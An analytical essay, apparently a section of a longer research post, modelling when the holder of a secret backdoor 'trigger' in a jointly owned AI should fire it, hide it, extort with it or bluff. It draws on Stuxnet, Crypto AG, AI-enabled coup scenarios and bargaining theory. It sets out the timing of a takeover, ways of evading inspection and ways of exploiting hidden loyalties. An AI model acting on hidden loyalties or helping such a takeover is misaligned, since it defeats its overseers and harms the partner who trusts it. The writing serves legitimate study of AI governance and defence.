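Unlike a die roll, the stakes of a merger also rise predictably as the parties hand over resources. A holder whose trigger works only once should keep waiting as long as the stakes grow faster than the trigger loses value through discounting and possible removal. If w and P are both 0.9, the stakes must grow by more than about 23% a year to justify waiting. If P is 0.3, they must grow by more than about 270% a year. A fast transfer therefore gives even the holder of a fragile trigger a reason to wait until the transfer is complete. After that, whether to keep waiting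 depends on the joint AI's own growth.

### Stuxnet as a test of the model

Axelrod and Iliev's main test case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. No government has formally admitted responsibility, but Axelrod and Iliev treat it as an American and Israeli operation.

They judge that Stuxnet had low persistence, because it relied on four zero-day exploits and might have failed if anyone had fixed the flaws. But it had good stealth. It damaged centrifuges by speeding them up in short bursts, made the control panel show normal readings, and escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high, since delaying Iran's programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a weapon. All three factors favour early use, and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could.

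This is a weak test because low persistence, high stealth and high stakes each favour early use. The model would have fitted the facts even if two of the three judgements were wrong. Iran's hurried attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had poor stealth, so Axelrod and Iliev explain it by high stakes alone. If analysts estimate the stakes after seeing what the attacker did, they can explain almost any early attack.

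Paulson and Griffin similarly argue in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that the stakes are too poorly defined to measure, and that every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political climate. They also object that the model treats future stakes as unrelated to present ones and leaves out losses after exposure, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany discovered the alleged American bugging of Angela Merkel's phone.

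Axelrod and Iliev partly anticipated the last objection. Stuxnet escaped from Natanz, which broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer and alerted other countries to weaknesses in their own infrastructure. Axelrod and Iliev thought the attackers should have counted such effects when estimating their gains, but probably gave them too little weight because they didn't expect the code to escape.

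Paulson and Griffin replace the stakes with separate estimates of gains and losses over time. They prove that if these estimates stay constant or change at a steady rate, the attacker should use the weapon either immediately or never. The same is true in the numerical example, where nothing changes from year to year and the holder only has to compare r with 4/9.

When Paulson and Griffin let the gains from Stuxnet vary at random, immediate use was always best if the variation was small, but only about 35% of the time if it was large. However, they picked the best moment in each simulation after seeing how the gains had turned out, which no real attacker could do. They also set persistence at 0.2 and stealth at 0.8, which made the worm four times as likely to survive being used as being kept in reserve. That might make sense if a worm already inside the plant no longer depends on the flaws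 that let it in, but it isn't how Axelrod and Iliev meant the terms, since they expected stealth to be lower than persistence.

Neither model includes a defender who reasons about the attacker. Axelrod and Iliev suggest extending theirs to two sides that can attack each other, which would cover a race between two trigger holders. In a joint AI, the partner might also respond to signs of rising stakes, for example by inspecting more often just before the transfer finishes.

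### Quiet use over many years

A holder might prefer to take a little at a time and never reveal that it has a trigger, which requires very high stealth. The longest-running publicly known example involves Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines for governments.

According to the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon*, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG in June 1970. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, used internal CIA and BND histories to describe what followed. The agencies weakened the company's machines so that they could read customers' messages, and the company sold its products to more than 120 countries. At times, including in the 1980s, its machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded. The CIA kept the operation going until 2018.

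An operation like this needs a stealth of about 0.986 a year to have even a 50% chance of lasting 48 years. At 0.95, its chance would be under 9%. Crypto AG came close to exposure several times. Documents released in the 1970s revealed correspondence between its founder and an American codebreaker, careless remarks by President Reagan and others alerted some targets, and Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992. The BND decided that the risk had become too great and left. The CIA had much the same information, but it bought the BND's share and carried on.

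The operation never caught its most important targets, the Soviet Union and China, which suspected the company's Western connections and didn't buy its machines. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, confirms that the CIA history is authentic, although the history gets some details about Switzerland wrong. The committee also found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that the company exported weak machines. The Swiss service didn't expose the operation, but began collecting the technical information it needed to read the messages itself, and later did so with American consent. A third party that discovers a hidden mechanism may therefore keep quiet to share the benefit.

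In the die example, a tool with persistence and stealth both at 0.98 is worth almost 30, because its owner can use it every year. The same tool with no stealth is worth about 4.5. But each quiet use normally gains much less than a takeover would.

For the holder of a trigger with r at 0.6, a single attempt to take control is worth 14 more than its honest share. Suppose the holder could instead skim a small amount each year, with a 2% annual chance that the partner finds out and the holder loses 40. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would have to skim about 2.4 a year to do as well as with the single attempt. If the annual chance of exposure were 10%, it would have to skim about 6.3 a year.

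One partner probably could not use a secret trigger in a joint AI to steal the other's resources unnoticed. A partner who receives less money or computing power than the agreement provides can find the shortfall by comparing the amounts, unless the joint AI also controls that partner's accounts. Stealing information is easier to hide because the victim still has it. Crypto AG's customers, for example, still had their messages after the CIA had read them.

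### Could a hidden loyalty really deliver control?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of how hidden loyalties in AI could lead to a seizure of power. Its scenario involves AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The head of an AI company could order such systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until loyal systems ran a country's military equipment. The company head could then order them to carry out a coup at any time.

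A merger could shorten this route to power considerably, because the partner hands over its resources voluntarily, whereas a coup plotter has to get loyal systems into institutions that other people control.

A plotter may not need to control everything. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that a successful coup depends largely on convincing everyone that it has already succeeded, because soldiers want to be on the winning side. If 10% of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing during a crisis, that could be enough. A partial takeover of a joint AI could likewise succeed if the unaffected parts stand aside, or turn into a damaging struggle if they resist. The partner can make resistance more likely by insisting,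 before the merger, that the AI resist any departure from the agreement without waiting for instructions.

Davidson also raised serious doubts about coups by AI companies. One is that if a company keeps a copy of a secretly loyal model, someone could expose it five years later with a test that didn't exist when the company trained it. A president who openly demands loyal military systems doesn't face this risk, because the loyalty is already public.

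A plotter might also doubt that the AI is loyal to it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that a company able to make an AI hide its loyalty from others should worry that the AI is hiding other goals from the company. Even a 5% chance of this might deter an executive who already lives comfortably. Davidson wasn't persuaded, because the company could have better tests than outsiders and might already have decided that the AI was safe enough to release. But he accepted that a plotter would want to spread its AI more widely than it otherwise would, so a company that feared misalignment would hesitate. That fear offers less protection in a merger, because both parties have already agreed to give the AI everything.

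The AI's control may also not extend far enough. Davidson expects a future military to consist of hundreds of specialised AI systems that control different equipment and interact in complicated ways. Even if the AI that helped design them were loyal to the plotter, it might not be able to make them all controllable, especially if people or other AIs reviewed its designs. A joint AI that ran factories, laboratories and data centres through many separate systems would have the same problem. Suppose the holder needs the trigger to activate, the AI to be truly loyal, its control to extend far enough, and the partner to react too late. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, r is about 41%, and the holder should not fire the trigger.

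Davidson suggested that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, though he called the number very made up. The estimate includes coups by a president as well as by a company, so it helps little in estimating r.

Perhaps the best defence is a second AI from a different developer. Davidson suggested that competing companies' models could check each other for secret loyalties, or that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's had the power to shut it down. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains that this should work because one principal is unlikely to have corrupted the models of every leading developer. The essay also warns that one company will probably pull too far ahead for its rivals' models to check its own.

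A merger removes this protection by design, since it replaces two separate AIs with one. The parties could keep another AI outside the merger and give it the power to stop the joint AI, but they would have to agree on who builds that AI, and each might then be tempted to hide a trigger in it instead.

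## Bargaining over terms while the trigger stays secret

So far the holder's agreed share has been fixed at 50, but the rivals would have to negotiate it, and they might renegotiate once the joint AI is running. A known weapon usually wins its owner better terms, but a secret trigger can't do this before the merger. Afterwards the holder has a reason to demand more but can't safely justify the demand.

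### Before the merger

A party's bargaining strength depends largely on what it gets if the talks fail. A takeover trigger leaves its holder's outside option at 35, because without a merger there is no joint AI to take over.

The trigger changes the value of reaching an agreement. If r is 0.8, merging and then firing the trigger brings the holder 100 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, or 82 on average. The agreed share makes no difference to the holder, who plans to take everything. The holder would therefore accept a share of 30, or even nothing, while an honest party would refuse anything below 35.

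| r | Average payoff from firing | Lowest share the holder would accept | Share below which it would fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 | 35 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 0 | 82 |

Once r passes about 28%, firing is worth more than the outside option, and the holder will agree to any share. This makes hard bargaining dangerous for the partner. A holder with r at 40% would keep to an even split, because 50 is better than the 46 it expects from firing. If the partner bargains it down to 40, it will agree and then fire. The partner thinks it has gained 10, but its expected payoff has dropped from 50 to 21.

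Unusual generosity over the split is therefore a warning sign, so a careful holder will bargain exactly as an honest party would. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes similar behaviour between states. In most models of crisis bargaining, states that are unwilling to fight pretend to be willing, but in Trager's model, states that are willing can pretend to be unwilling so that they catch the other side unprepared. Trager compares this with secret alliances, which deter nobody but give an adversary no reason to take countermeasures.

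Suppose the partner tests its rival by offering 30. If the offer really is final, the test achieves nothing. An honest rival refuses, while a careless holder accepts and the partner then calls off the merger. Either way, both sides get 35, as they would have without negotiating.

The test is useful only if the partner plans to improve its offer after a refusal, and a careful holder will expect that. The holder should refuse 30 whenever the partner is more likely to improve the offer than to take an acceptance at face value. Low offers therefore catch only holders who are careless or who believe a bluff.

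Accepting an offer of 30 doesn't prove that a rival has a trigger, because an honest rival may be further behind in the race than it appears and have an outside option of only 20. For example, the partner might initially think there is a 10% chance that its rival has a trigger it would fire. If half of all such trigger holders would accept 30 and 5% of honest rivals would, an acceptance raises that probability to about 53% and a refusal lowers it to 5.5%. If only a tenth of holders would accept, an acceptance raises it to 18% and a refusal barely changes it.

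The partner may learn more by negotiating over inspections than over shares. A holder that intends to fire the trigger gains nothing from a larger share, but gains 0.9 from each percentage point of r. It would rather give up 10 of its share than allow an inspection that cuts r by a single point. It can safely imitate how an honest party haggles over money, but it may lose the trigger if it imitates an honest party's openness to inspection. However, an honest company with trade secrets might also resist inspection.

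### After the joint AI is running

After the transfer, the trigger affects what the holder gets if talks fail. Suppose the merger agreement comes up for renewal. If the parties can't agree, they dismantle the joint AI and go back to competing, which is worth 35 to each. An honest party would accept any share above 35. A holder with r at 0.8 can fire the trigger before the joint AI is dismantled, so its fallback is 82.

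The holder could still accept any offer and fire afterwards. But if it fires, it can expect 82 and the partner only 7, for a total of 89 instead of 100. Any split that gives the holder between 82 and 93 would therefore be better for both than an attack. The partner doesn't know this and believes the holder will settle for a little over 35, so a demand for 85 looks absurd to it.

A weaker trigger can cause a more avoidable breakdown. Suppose a holder with r at 0.4 has accepted its 50 and left the trigger unused. The partner now asks for 60, expecting the holder to give way because 40 is better than 35. With the trigger, the holder's fallback is 46, so it refuses without saying why. The partner assumes this is a bluff and insists, and the holder fires. On average the holder gets 46 and the partner 21. Both would have done better under the old terms, and the partner would not have asked for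 60 if it had known about the trigger.

The same thing can happen when the partner knows the risk. Suppose it believes there is a 20% chance that its rival has a trigger with r at 0.4. It can offer 46, which any rival would accept, and keep 54. Or it can offer 35, which leaves it with 65 if its rival is honest but leads to an attack if the rival has a trigger. The lower offer is worth more on average, at 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 21 = 56.2, so the partner does better by risking an attack. It should offer 46 only if it puts the chance of a trigger above 25%.

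If the possible trigger had an r of 0.8, the partner would have to offer 82 to be safe. This offer would be worthwhile only if the partner thought the chance of a trigger was above 81%. A more dangerous trigger therefore makes the partner less likely to offer enough to prevent an attack.

### Fearon's two explanations

Political scientists have studied the same kind of breakdown in wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, since fighting is costly and some settlement would nearly always leave both better off. He found two main reasons they might still fail to agree.

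One reason states fight instead of settling is that they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Ignorance alone isn't enough, because the states could ask each other. But each wants a better deal, so a weak state will claim to be strong if the claim might work. In Fearon's model, one state makes a single demand after hearing whatever the other announces. If a state loses nothing by making an announcement, announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. The holder of a secret trigger has the same difficulty when hinting at an undisclosed advantage, because a party without a trigger could drop the same hint to get a larger share.

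States also hide strengths that they would lose by revealing them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a plan that exploited them. The Russians might have compromised if they had understood this, but they would have had no reason to believe a bare announcement, and the details would have helped them defeat the plan. The holder of a secret trigger is in much the same position as Japan.

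The partner is also unlikely to infer from the holder's stubbornness that it has a secret trigger. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders took an adversary's tough bargaining as a sign that it was militarily stronger than they had thought, although they often revised their view of how determined it was. The stubbornness could also have an innocent explanation, such as a different idea of fairness. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites experiments in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal. Average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, compared with 42% to 48% among Western university students.

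Fearon's other explanation is that the parties can't commit to keeping an agreement. Two gunslingers might each most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefer living in peace to risking a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on a promise of peace, even if each knows exactly what the other wants. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate, and neither can a partner who has lost everything in a takeover.

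Concessions can make this problem worse if they change who is stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and war followed. A merger is a much larger concession, since each party hands over everything it could have used to resist.

### Why Powell gives commitment more weight

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that private information explains too little about why states go to war. If it were the only obstacle to a settlement, a fully informed state would always rather satisfy its opponent with concessions than fight. But Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

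Private information also doesn't explain long wars well. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, notes that a quarter of civil wars last at least ten years, by which time the two sides usually know each other's strength well. He calls his emphasis on commitment a research bet that no theorem supports, and accepts that private information may explain why the fighting starts.

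Powell's main explanation is a large, rapid shift in power. A side that is strong now but expects to weaken can lock in a good result by fighting today. Its opponent would like to prevent this by offering concessions, but would have to make many of them after the shift, when it no longer has a reason to. If the shift is larger than what the two sides would lose by fighting, no believable promise is enough.

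*War as a Commitment Problem* also deals with prizes that can't be divided, which Fearon had treated as a possible third explanation for war. Powell points out that the parties could draw lots for such a prize, so the obstacle is that the loser might not honour the result. A joint AI was supposed to remove that obstacle by carrying out the bargain itself, including any lottery. A secret trigger brings it back, because one party can override the result.

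*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's explanations to states racing to build superintelligent AI, and also identifies commitment as the more serious problem. Powell's argument about shifting power fits a joint AI very well, but the evidence about the length of civil wars has little bearing on a trigger that the holder fires once.

### Why revealing the trigger solves only one problem

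A secret trigger creates an information problem, because the partner doesn't know what the holder can fall back on if bargaining fails. It also creates a commitment problem, because the holder can't bind itself not to use the trigger. If the partner learned about the trigger and believed it was real, only the information problem would disappear.

Suppose the partner learns before the merger that r is 0.8. The holder will leave the trigger alone only if its share is at least 82. The partner won't merge for less than 35, so it can offer at most 65. No split works, even though both parties now have the same information. If r were 0.5, any share for the holder between 55 and 65 would work, and revealing the trigger could save the merger. A workable split exists only if r is no higher than about 0.61.

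After the transfer, the partner would accept any split that gave it more than 7, but it would have trouble committing to one. It would look for the trigger and remove it, which would return its fallback to 35, and it would never again leave the holder more than 65. A holder that foresees this will prefer to fire at once and get 82. In Powell's terms, removing the trigger would raise the partner's fallback by 28, which is more than the 11 saved by avoiding the attack.

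The partner could close the gap with a nonrefundable advance payment of at least 17. The parties could also have the joint AI enforce the new split, but the partner would have to give up its right to leave the merger. Even then, the holder could fire the trigger until the partner removed it.

### Does the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem apply?

A well-known theorem in economics describes how private information can prevent worthwhile deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller with one object and a possible buyer, both of whom care only about their average gain. Ideally, the sale would go ahead whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and never otherwise. They proved that no bargaining procedure can achieve this under the following conditions:

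- Each person knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and the two values are independent.
- The ranges of possible values overlap, and any value within each range is possible.
- Each person can refuse to take part and will do so if they expect to lose by it.
- No outsider subsidises the deal.

The seller gains by exaggerating the object's value and the buyer by understating it. A procedure can make honesty worthwhile only by letting each keep enough of the gain from the sale, and there isn't enough gain to satisfy both. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. It misses about 44% of worthwhile sales but still captures 84% of the possible gains, because the sales it misses are the least valuable ones.

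The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a merger with a secret trigger. It assumes that each side knows what the deal is worth to it, but the merger's worth to the partner depends on whether its rival has a trigger, which the partner can't know. The theorem also assumes a continuous range of possible values, and here there may be only a few. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which each person's value can take only two levels, and a fixed price leads to trade exactly when trade is worthwhile. A rival that either has a trigger of known reliability or has none is closer to that example than to the continuous case the theorem covers.

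*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, by Fey and Ramsay, is a closer match. It adapts the method to conflicts in which some settlement is always better than fighting. When countries are uncertain only about each other's costs of war, some procedures avoid war completely. But when they are uncertain about each other's strength and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war.

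A hidden r counts as uncertainty about strength, because a higher r helps the holder and hurts the partner. An attack also wastes fairly little when r is 0.8, on average 11 of the 100. However, Fey and Ramsay assume that both countries have private information, so their result fits best when either party might have a trigger.

More rounds of offers might help the parties find a settlement. *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* describes a model in which the parties can reach a peaceful agreement as long as the dissatisfied side isn't too impatient. But a trigger holder has good reason to be impatient. If the trigger's persistence is 0.9 a year, r falls from 0.8 to 0.72 over a year of talks, and the holder's fallback falls from 82 to about 75.

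## Revealing the trigger to extract concessions

Instead of attacking, the holder could tell its partner about the trigger and demand a larger share. With r at 0.8 and the joint AI already running, an attack is worth 82 to the holder and 7 to the partner, so a settlement gives them another 11 to share. If they split the 11 equally, the holder would get 87.5 and the partner 12.5.

The holder loses something by warning its partner. A trigger works largely because the partner doesn't know about it, and a partner that has just received a demand will start looking for it.

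### What a threat needs

The economist Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat works only if the other side hears and believes it. Some threats are easy to believe because the threatener would want to carry them out anyway, as when a shop says it will cut its prices if a competitor does. Others would hurt the threatener too, such as a threat to hold a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The threatener would rather not carry these out, so it has to bind itself in advance.

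When r is 0.8, the holder's threat is easy to believe because the holder would gain by carrying it out. When r is below 4/9, the holder would lose by carrying it out, so a partner who knows this can ignore the threat.

Threatening to use a disabling trigger always has a credibility problem, because carrying out the threat would hurt the holder too. Suppose the joint AI is worth 100, split equally, and stopping it would leave each party with 20. The partner would accept a share as low as 20 to prevent that, so a believable threat could win the holder up to 80. But if the partner refuses, the holder would lose 30 by carrying out the threat.

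Schelling described several ways to make such a threat believable. The threatener can stake its reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent who is paid to act and loses nothing by doing so. It can also give up control, as someone does by visibly carrying explosives that any assault would set off. That person is safer than someone who could still decide not to detonate them. Reputation probably helps the holder little, because two parties who have merged everything may never bargain with anyone else. An automatic shutdown that only payment can prevent would be more convincing, but the partner would have to see that the holder can't cancel it, and anything that shows how it works also helps the partner disarm it.

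It is dangerous for both sides to bind themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AIs that can make credible commitments might lock in incompatible demands. For example, the holder might commit to stopping the joint AI unless it gets 80, while the partner commits to never paying. Schelling noted that after a threat fails, both sides want to undo the commitment but may be unable to agree on how.

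The partner can also prepare before any threat is made. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm. Threatening someone who can't comply is pointless. The parties to a merger could similarly build the joint AI so that neither can change the agreed shares. The holder of a disabling trigger would then gain nothing from it. But the holder of a reliable takeover trigger would still gain by firing it, and the partner could no longer offer a larger share to prevent that.

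### How much a warning costs the holder

Let c be the chance that a warned partner neutralises the trigger before the holder can fire it. The trigger's reliability then falls from 0.8 to 0.8(1 − c). The holder will carry out the threat only if this is still above 4/9:

0.8(1 − c) > 4/9, so c < 4/9.

The two limits are equal only by coincidence. With r at 0.6, for instance, c would have to be below 26%.

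Even a believable threat may be worse for the holder than firing without warning. The warning weakens the holder's position in the talks. If the parties still divide the gain from settling equally, the holder now gets 87.5 − 50c, which is more than the 82 from a surprise attack only if c is below 11%. If c is between 11% and 44%, the partner should believe the threat, but the holder would have done better to fire without warning.

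| r | Firing without warning | Settlement if the warning costs nothing | Threat is believable if c is below | Settling beats a surprise attack if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 68.75 | 11% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 75 | 26% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 73 | 81.25 | 37% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 87.5 | 44% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 91 | 93.75 | 51% | 5% |

Extortion works only if both conditions hold. They allow the highest c, the partner's chance of neutralising the trigger, when r is about 0.6, and even then c must be below about one in four. If r is much lower, a small loss of reliability makes the threat empty, and if r is much higher, an attack wastes so little that the holder has almost nothing to gain by settling.

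Talks also give a warned partner time to neutralise the trigger. Suppose it has a 5% chance of doing so each day. With r at 0.8, the holder must reach a deal within two days to do better than a surprise attack, and by the twelfth day its threat is no longer credible. The partner therefore has a reason to stall, and Schelling's list of a target's defences includes pretending not to understand and being impossible to reach. But stalling is risky, because the holder still gains by firing at any point in the first eleven days.

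How the partner treats a holder who backs down also matters. Schelling observed that an enemy needs a tolerable alternative to fighting, and that a threat works only with an implied promise not to strike those who comply. The same applies to the partner's reply. If the partner dissolves the merger as soon as it hears the demand, the holder has only 35 to fall back on, and firing is worthwhile until c reaches about 65%. If the partner lets the holder keep its 50 in return for giving up the trigger, the limit stays at 44%. But a holder who can always retreat to 50 has less to lose by making the demand.

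### When states reveal secret weapons

Military planners have a similar problem with secret weapons. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has a machine that will destroy all life after a nuclear attack but hasn't yet told anyone. The machine deters nobody because it is secret, and it would have worked just as well if the Soviets had announced it. But many real secret capabilities stop working once the enemy understands them. A government can claim to have one without giving details, but its rival will probably not believe it. If the government proves the claim, the rival can develop a defence.

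In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the adversary may struggle to develop countermeasures. Their cases show how these conditions work:

- In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried ballistic missiles. It kept this secret because it feared that the Soviets would respond, for example by making the submarines quieter. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability.
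- CANOPY WING was an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The United States had nothing to replace it with, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly cheaply, so the Americans kept quiet.
- In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released radio messages it had intercepted from Soviet air defences. This exposed Soviet lies about the incident. The method of interception was nothing special, and changing the communications would have been expensive for a slow-moving part of the Soviet military.
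- In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. In 1988 CIA analysts knew of no Soviet system for countering stealth.

The evidence for two of these is thin. The information about CANOPY WING comes from East German intelligence, and the account of the stealth deception relies on one of the people who ran it. The submarine case is better evidence of the damage exposure does, since the Americans lost the ability. However, they didn't choose to reveal it, so the case doesn't show what they could have gained by doing so.

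In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu asked when a state should reveal a secret capability during a crisis. They used a formal model because states hide and exaggerate their strength, which makes the historical record unreliable. They found three situations in which revealing makes sense. A state can reveal the capability instead of using force when it is much stronger than its rival realises. It can also do so to make a reckless rival reconsider when the two are evenly matched, or to stop rivals from underrating it after it has done badly in another conflict.

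Each situation has a counterpart in a merger. A holder with r at 0.8 is far stronger than its partner believes. The partner may also be unknowingly taking a risk, as in the earlier example where it asks for 60 and r is 0.4. Revealing the trigger gives the partner a reason to drop the demand, but only while c is below about 17%. The last situation could arise if the holder's own research went badly and the partner used this as a reason to renegotiate.

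Jensen and colleagues recognise that a rival can use the time after a disclosure to develop countermeasures. But many of their examples are weapons such as hypersonic missiles, which still work after a rival learns about them. A trigger is much easier to lose, so its holder has to weigh the benefit of correcting the partner's beliefs against a larger downside. Jensen and colleagues also report that the political scientist Robert Axelrod saw little use in revealing new capabilities in peacetime, because they are most valuable as a surprise during a war.

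### Would a joint AI be hard to fix?

After construction, the holder probably can't replace a trigger it has revealed. By Green and Long's first condition, it should therefore keep the trigger secret. Whether their other condition is met depends on the joint AI.

The holder's protection comes from the time retraining takes, and a high cost of retraining adds little. At the settlement of 87.5, the partner gives up 37.5 of its original 50, so it would be willing to spend almost that much on retraining if it could finish in time. If retraining takes three months and the holder can fire the trigger within an hour, the holder has little to fear from retraining.

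The partner may have quicker options than finding the trigger. It could stop the holder from reaching the joint AI, for example by cutting off the holder's access or having the AI ignore new instructions for a while. This wouldn't work if the trigger were an event in the world that the partner couldn't control, or if the holder could reach the AI through the public or through a system that the partner had to keep open.

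An AI that both parties depend on is harder to isolate. If it runs hospitals, factories and payment systems, the partner can't just switch it off for inspection. The partner might have to clean a copy and then move everything over to it, which could take weeks. This keeps c low and so strengthens a takeover threat. Shared dependence also makes a disabling threat more frightening but harder to believe, because the holder needs the hospitals and payment systems too.

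Early in the merger, the partner still has its own systems and can go back to them, so it loses little by stopping the joint AI. A holder who plans to extort will therefore wait, just as one who plans to attack will. A working backup is useful to the partner even if the partner never finds a trigger, because it can switch to the backup and pause the joint AI when a demand arrives.

### Bluffs

A party without a trigger can make the same demand. Suppose the partner thinks there is a probability b that the trigger exists, and that a real holder has r at 0.8 and will fire if the partner refuses. Accepting the demand leaves the partner with 12.5. Refusing leaves it with 7 if the trigger exists and 50 if it doesn't, or 50 − 43b on average. The partner should therefore accept only if b is above 87%. Even if the holder asks for only 82, the least it would settle for, b has to be above 74%, and few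 partners would be that certain after an announcement without proof.

A bluffer does better by demanding less and claiming a weaker trigger. If the claimed trigger has an r of 0.5, firing it would leave the holder with 55 and the partner with 17.5. A demand for 60 would leave the partner with 40, so the partner should accept if b is above 31%. The holder of a reliable trigger would get 82 by firing it, so it would lose out by demanding only 60. Small demands are therefore more likely to come from bluffers or holders of weak triggers.

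The parties could agree beforehand on a penalty for falsely claiming to have a trigger. If an exposed bluffer ends up with 10 instead of 50, a bluffer who demands 60 risks 40 to gain 10, which is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. For a demand of 87.5, the chance must be above about 52%. The penalty should not apply to a holder who surrenders a real trigger, because a holder who faced the same 10 after a refused demand would have nothing to lose by firing the trigger, however unreliable it was.

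Looking strong can persuade people even when the strength is missing. In *Article Review 145* (2020), Holmes, a professor of naval strategy, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck. American ships had better technology but looked weaker because they kept their missiles inside the hull. The partner in a joint AI can't see a secret trigger, so it has to judge the claim from the claimant's skill, its part in building the AI, and how hard it resisted inspection. A bluffer could match a genuine holder on all three.

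Holmes also cites Henry Kissinger's formula, in which deterrence is the product of capability, will and the adversary's belief in both. Because these multiply, a trigger that nobody believes in is useless as a threat. Belief alone isn't enough in the formula either, but a bluff, which relies only on belief, can succeed as long as nobody tests it.

A bluff may be useful even if the partner never concedes anything. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* treats what a state reveals as a way to influence its competitor's response, and such competition can include bluffs that lead a rival to waste money on defences. This benefits the bluffer if the rivals remain separate, but in a merger the bluffer also loses, because any search for the trigger that slows the joint AI leaves less for both parties to share.

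### Demonstrating a trigger

The holder could overcome the partner's disbelief by announcing a small, harmless action in advance and then using the trigger to carry it out. Stealth aircraft offer a precedent, because the Soviets learned about their effect without learning enough about its cause.

However, the partner can examine everything that reached the joint AI just before the demonstration, and compare the AI's internal activity then with its activity at other times. Unlike the Soviets, who had no captured stealth aircraft to take apart, the partner has the whole machine. A demonstration could easily raise c from a few per cent to above 11%, the level beyond which extortion is worse than a surprise attack.

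Making the joint AI do something odd on command shows the partner that the AI responds to the trigger, but not whether it would win a struggle for control, which the holder also needs to prove. Holmes warns that a weapon too secret to practise with may perform badly or not at all, so a demonstration also gives the holder useful practice. But if the demonstration fails, the holder has admitted to planting a trigger that doesn't work.

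Schelling suggested dividing a large threat into smaller ones, so that the threatener can carry out the first few to show that it would carry out the rest. A donor might cut aid slightly after each misuse of funds instead of threatening to end it. A holder could do this with a trigger that briefly disables a small part of the joint AI, provided that the partner can't find the trigger after its first use. Seizing control is much harder to do in stages, because a partner who has lost a tenth of the system will fight for the rest.

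A holder with several triggers could reveal one and say that it has more. Revealing one shows that the holder was able and willing to plant a trigger, which a bluffer might not be. Having several also fits Green and Long's condition that a capability should be replaceable. But a holder with only one trigger could reveal it and bluff about having others. Any remaining triggers may also not survive, because retraining can erase hidden behaviours that nobody has found, as Huang and colleagues showed in smaller models. If all the triggers have a similar origin, finding one may also help the partner find the rest.

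### Agreeing on a check in advance

Slepnev proposed a way for an AI to prove that it has a secret advantage and still benefit from it. Suppose AI A has hidden information that would help it in a war with AI B, but B could use that information to remove the advantage. B can first commit to giving A a larger share if the information is genuine, which it could do by letting A watch it build a successor that contains the promise. A then reveals the information, they check it using a procedure both have accepted, and A receives the larger share even though it has lost its advantage.

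In the case of the joint AI, B might promise the holder 87.5 if the check confirms a trigger with r at 0.8, and only 35 if it doesn't. A genuine holder would accept, since 87.5 is more than the 82 it gets from firing, and a bluffer would refuse. B would also prefer the 12.5 it would keep to the 7 it expects from an attack.

Slepnev's critics raised several objections:

- If A needs to inspect B's successor to trust the promise, B has to expose its own secrets. Both sides might then have to show each other everything and hand their resources to a neutral arbiter, so they would need something close to a merged AI before they could start bargaining.
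- A gives something away simply by saying that it has an advantage, because B can start preparing for it.
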